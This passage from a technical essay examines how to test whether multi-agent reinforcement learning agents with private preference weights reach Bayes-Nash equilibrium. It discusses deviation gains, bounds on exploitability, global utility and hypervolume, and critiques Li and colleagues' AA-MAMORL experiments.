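Averaging the gains over an agent's types estimates Gᵢ, and the largest gain gives the stricter measure. A tester can also train one type-conditioned policy for all types, which takes less compute but may miss gains for rare types.

The new policy must receive only the information that the chosen agent has. In the two-road equilibrium, a vehicle that could see its neighbour's weight would never enter a crowded road, and its average utility would rise from 0.618 to 0.655. This increase is not a deviation gain, because no vehicle can improve on 0.618 with the information it has.

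*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* measures deviations in this more demanding way. It uses ten training seeds and 60 test profiles, each of which fixes a weight vector for both agents. For each profile, the candidate deviations include a new policy trained for 600 episodes against the other agent's frozen policy. The deviating agent can therefore adapt to the other agent's particular weights instead of the whole distribution of weights. If the best responses are exact, the average gain from deviating across profiles is at least as large as the Bayesian deviation gain. A small average would therefore indicate an approximate BNE, but a large average would not rule one out.

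Step 4 requires fresh episodes because luck inflates the best candidate's score. In a two-stage auction where the true gain was zero, Pieroth and colleagues' search strongly overestimated the gain when it used few simulated games. *DiffNash* (2026), which presents a method for games with continuous actions, reduces this problem by scoring candidates against 100 samples of the opponent's play and then rescoring the winner against 1,000.

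### Why a trained best response gives only a lower bound

The deviation gain is a maximum over all possible policies, so the gain from a trained best response is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error. A large gain from the trained policy proves that the agents are not in equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the policy was trained badly.

In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) use an extreme case to illustrate what they call the false precision problem. If an algorithm searches for an equilibrium of an auction but allows only bids of zero, it immediately reports a perfect equilibrium, because no permitted bid does better. The researchers avoid this problem by checking the result against all possible bids, including those the search left out.

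The same difficulty arises in poker. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game too large for anyone to compute an exact best response. The paper instead used a simplified opponent that looks for the best immediate reply, assuming that nobody will bet again in that hand. This opponent won four times as much from earlier programs as it would have won from a player who folded every hand, but it lost heavily to the new program. The paper acknowledges that either the new program was much harder to exploit or the simplified opponent was too weak to find the program's mistakes.

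A stronger search for the best response can tighten the estimate of exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained the best response using both search and reinforcement learning. Their estimate converged to the exact value in small games, and in large games the method learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero. The estimate is still a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

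Testing can also take far more computation than training. For auctions without a known equilibrium, Heidekrüger and colleagues calculated their estimates only once every 100 training steps, because each bidder's estimate required about a thousand times as many simulated auctions as one training step.

### When an upper bound is possible

Certifying an approximate equilibrium requires an upper bound on how much any type could gain by deviating. Checking more types does not provide one, because a type between those checked could gain more. Bosshard and colleagues give such a bound for auctions in which valuations are independent and bounded and each bidder's utility is linear in its valuation.

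Their argument starts from the fact that, when a bidder's bid is fixed, its expected utility is linear in its valuation. The utility of the best possible bid at each valuation is the highest of all these lines, so its graph is convex and lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points. If a strategy uses one bid for a whole interval of valuations, the most a bidder can gain by changing its bid in that interval is therefore no greater than the larger of the gains available at the two ends.

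Weight vectors have the same linear structure, so the argument also applies to the two roads. If both vehicles use a threshold of 0.6, the fast road is empty 60 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.6w, while the safe road is worth 1 − w. Vehicles with weights below 0.6 take the safe road. This is the best choice at both w = 0 and w = 0.6, so no type in between can gain by switching. Vehicles with weights from 0.6 to 1 take the fast road. At w = 0.6 they get 0.36 but could get 0.40 on the safe road, and at w = 1 the fast road is the best choice. The best replies at w = 0, 0.6 and 1 are therefore enough to show that no type can gain more than 0.04.

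The same approach could work for longer tasks if each agent's weights stay fixed during an episode and are independent of what the others know. A trained network usually changes its behaviour slightly with every change in the weights, so the designer would have to round the weights to a grid before passing them to the network. The designer would also need an exact best reply at each grid point, or at least an upper bound on its value, which is harder because a trained reply provides neither. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* that even the bound for auctions ignores errors from sampling and from the search for the best bid.

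Pieroth and Sandholm's bounds include both kinds of error and need only samples of types and bids. The sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many. The bounds also require bids to change neither too quickly nor too slowly with the bidder's type. If bids change too slowly, many types bid almost the same amount, and a tiny increase in a rival's bid can greatly change the rival's chance of winning. When types are correlated, they group similar types together and can bound only the average gain, not each type's gain.

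Pieroth and colleagues prove that, for games with several stages, their estimate becomes an upper bound as the grid and the number of simulations grow without limit. The proof requires that payoffs are continuous and that small changes in what players observe don't cause abrupt changes in behaviour. The bound covers only smooth deviations that don't randomise. They use a game in which a follower rewards a leader only for choosing exactly √2 to show why some such condition is necessary. A grid of fractions never contains √2, however fine it is, so a search over it can't find the reward.

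### Global utility

Training papers more often report global utility, which measures how well the agents do together. On the two roads, suppose a designer wants the common threshold t that gives the vehicles the highest average utility. If both use t, each gets

t(1 − t²)/2 + t − t²/2,

which is highest when 3t² + 2t = 3, or t ≈ 0.721. The table compares this rule with the equilibrium and with a threshold of 1/2.

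| Threshold both use | Average utility | Deviation gain (average over types) | Largest gain for a single type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.021 | 0.250 |
| 0.618 (equilibrium) | 0.618 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.721 (highest total utility) | 0.634 | 0.017 | 0.240 |

The last rule is unstable because a vehicle with a weight of 0.7 would gain by breaking it. The rule assigns that vehicle the safe road, which is worth 0.3 to it. But the other vehicle leaves the fast road empty 72 per cent of the time, so the fast road is worth 0.505 to it.

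Moving from 0.5 to 0.618 raises global utility and brings the vehicles to equilibrium, but moving on to 0.721 raises it further even though the vehicles are no longer in equilibrium. An increase in global utility therefore doesn't show that agents are approaching an equilibrium. The welfare guarantees for auctions don't help either, because they show that equilibrium implies good joint performance, but not the reverse.

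### The experiments of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues tested AA-MAMORL in nine environments, with ten training seeds each. Its attention critic receives every agent's weights during training. In every environment, each agent's weights were a fixed linear function of its observation. The researchers measured global utility as the average of the agents' utilities over 128 starting states.

The table shows five of the environments. In Catch, agents surround a target that tries to escape, and in Escort they accompany a moving target. In Mountain Walker they carry a package quickly but steadily. In Spread they cover a set of landmarks while saving energy, and in Tag a group of slower agents chases a faster one. The third column shows the global-preference method, whose agents see every weight vector when they act. In the own-weights baseline, each agent learns only from its own observation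 and weights. The last column shows ordinary MADDPG, trained on weighted sums of the rewards.

| Environment | AA-MAMORL | All weights visible | Own weights only | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 528.1 | 255.9 | 161.0 | 397.8 |
| Escort | 613.8 | 569.9 | 290.0 | 316.0 |
| Mountain Walker | −25.8 | −31.4 | −102.4 | −100.9 |
| Spread | −53.8 | −128.3 | −130.7 | −198.0 |
| Tag | −15.0 | −57.8 | −145.2 | −105.1 |

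AA-MAMORL had the highest global utility in all nine environments, often by a margin much larger than the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that it trains agents to perform well together.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the own-weights baseline's poor results support their Theorem 1, according to which the BNE concept is inapplicable when agents know only the distribution of each other's weights. The experiment cannot support this, because AA-MAMORL's agents also act on their own observations and weights alone. Both methods give the agents the same information at execution, so the difference between 528.1 and 161.0 in Catch must come from training. Theorem 1 also concerns weights drawn independently at random, whereas the weights in these experiments depend on observations, a case in which an equilibrium exists according to the paper's own Theorem 3.

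The comparison with the global-preference method makes the theorem's relevance still more doubtful. In Catch, AA-MAMORL's agents got about twice as much as that method's agents, even though only the latter could see everyone's weights at execution. Li and colleagues attribute the global-preference method's weakness there to a lack of consensus among agents with conflicting preferences. Another possible reason is that its critic has no attention layer.

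It is also unclear which part of the training helps. AA-MAMORL differs from the own-weights baseline in several ways, including the central critic, the attention layer and the weights that the critic receives. MADDPG did better than the own-weights baseline in seven of the nine environments, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from having a central critic. Because the weights are a fixed function of the observations, a critic that receives everyone's observations could learn to infer the weights without receiving them.

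Li and colleagues take AA-MAMORL's better performance as a sign of convergence towards the BNE, but they don't report deviation gains. Global utility is especially hard to interpret in the Tag, Push and Adversary environments because it averages over opposing agents. Suppose three pursuers in a game of tag each gain 10 from a catch and the evader loses 10. Each catch then raises the average by 5, so a training method could improve its score by producing an evader that is bad at escaping. Such an evader would have a large deviation gain.

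### Hypervolume

The second measure in these experiments, hypervolume, describes a set of solutions instead of a single one. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Hypervolume is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the solutions that no other solution dominates.

For example, suppose the reward vectors are (4, 1) and (1, 4) and the reference point is (0, 0). Each vector forms a rectangle of area 4, and the rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 7. Adding (2, 2), which neither of the others dominates, raises it to 8. However, no agent with a weight vector would choose (2, 2), because it is worth 2 whatever the weights are, while the better of the other two is always worth at least 2.5.

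*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) considers hypervolume inapplicable when utility is known to be linear, as it is in Li and colleagues' work. AA-MAMORL had the highest hypervolume in six of the nine environments. In Mountain Walker it reached 3,346, compared with 2,116 for the global-preference method and at most 22 for the others. In Catch and Escort, a method designed for single agents had the highest hypervolume but much lower global utility than AA-MAMORL.

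Other common measures don't test for equilibrium either. *MOMAland* (2024), the benchmark that supplied four of the nine environments, describes an expected-utility measure for linear utilities. Xia and Herrmann use it alongside hypervolume and a measure of how evenly the solutions are spread. The expected-utility measure takes the utility of the best policy in the trained set for each weight vector, then averages over the weights. This makes sense when one decision-maker chooses the team's joint policy. With private utilities, each agent chooses only its own part of the joint policy, and may gain by deviating from the part that the best joint policy assigns to it.

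### When agents disclose their plans

Ropke and colleagues' experiments on preference communication show that a stable utility can be misleading. They averaged the results over 100 trials of 5,000 plays in each of five small matrix games. Agent 1's utility was x² + y² and agent 2's was xy, where x and y are average rewards, as in the left-right game that has no equilibrium. In the versions with communication, an agent announced its next action or its whole policy.

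Two of the games have no Nash equilibrium, and the agents' policies in them kept cycling because at least one agent always had a reason to change. Their average utilities still levelled off, even without communication, so a reader of the utility plots might have concluded that the agents had converged. In one of these games, the left-right game, some agent can always gain at least 2/3 by deviating, so a deviation test would have immediately shown that the agents were not in equilibrium.

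Disclosure produced cycles in games that have equilibria. In one game, one equilibrium gives agents 1 and 2 utilities of 17 and 4, and the other gives them 13 and 6. Self-interested agents took turns announcing an action, and each announced the one that led to its preferred equilibrium, so the pair alternated between the two. Their average rewards were (3.5, 1.5), which gives agent 1 a utility of 14.5 and agent 2 a utility of 5.25. Ropke and colleagues point out that this is a cyclic Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by switching to another cycle of policies.

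Utilities also oscillated in a game with only one equilibrium, but for a different reason. In some runs, agent 1 never learned its best reply to one of agent 2's announcements. The two kinds of oscillation look similar on a plot of utilities. A tester could tell them apart by freezing the whole cycle, including the announcements, and training a new policy against it. The deviation gain would be zero in the first game and positive in the second.

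In these experiments, agents without communication usually reached an equilibrium where one existed, so disclosure was not necessary for reaching one. When agents could choose whether to communicate in the games without an equilibrium, agent 1 eventually did so about 80 per cent of the time and agent 2 only about 20 per cent. Ropke and colleagues explain that agent 2 could already get its best outcome without announcing anything, so an announcement could only worsen its outcome. But like the opponent-modelling experiments, these used fixed utility functions, so they don't test whether disclosure is necessary for a BNE.

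### An experiment that would separate the views

A decisive experiment would vary what the agents and the critic know about the weights, keep everything else the same, and measure the deviation gain. The simulator would draw the weights independently at random, so that no network could infer them from observations. One group of agents would train with a critic that receives every agent's weights, and another with an otherwise identical critic that receives only the weights of the agent it evaluates. In both groups, each policy would receive only its own agent's observation and weights. In a third group, each policy would receive every agent's weights during both training and execution.

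The four views make different predictions about the results.

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Agents must see or model each other's utilities | Without the others' weights in the critic, the deviation gain stays large however long training lasts |
| A shared prior is enough | The deviation gain approaches zero with either critic, though perhaps at different speeds |
| Agents must update their beliefs while they act | Policies without explicit beliefs have a small gain from the start of an episode but a large one after rare histories |
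| Agents need no beliefs about others' utilities | Agents that learn only from their own payoffs have little regret while they keep learning, but may have a deviation gain once the designer freezes their average policies |

To test the third prediction, the tester would have to choose histories and start the deviating agent after them, in the middle of an episode. The tester would also need several kinds of task. In the game where three players each want to mismatch the next, gradient learning moves away from the equilibrium even with a perfect critic, so failure there would not show that the agents lacked information about utilities. Gradient learning usually succeeds in auctions, so success there would not show that agents never need this information.

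Some of the tasks should be small enough to compute exact best responses, so that the tester can compare the gain a trained response finds with an upper bound. The tester can also plant a known mistake. For instance, if both vehicles use a threshold of 1/2, a trained best response should find an average gain of about 0.021. If it finds no gain there, its failure to find one in a larger task is weak evidence of equilibrium.

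An easier first step would be to freeze the policies from the nine environments of Li and colleagues and train a new policy for each agent in turn. If the new policies gained much more against the own-weights baseline than against AA-MAMORL, this would suggest that the attention critic brings agents closer to equilibrium. If the gains were small for both, the two methods might have reached different equilibria, one of which is better for the group.
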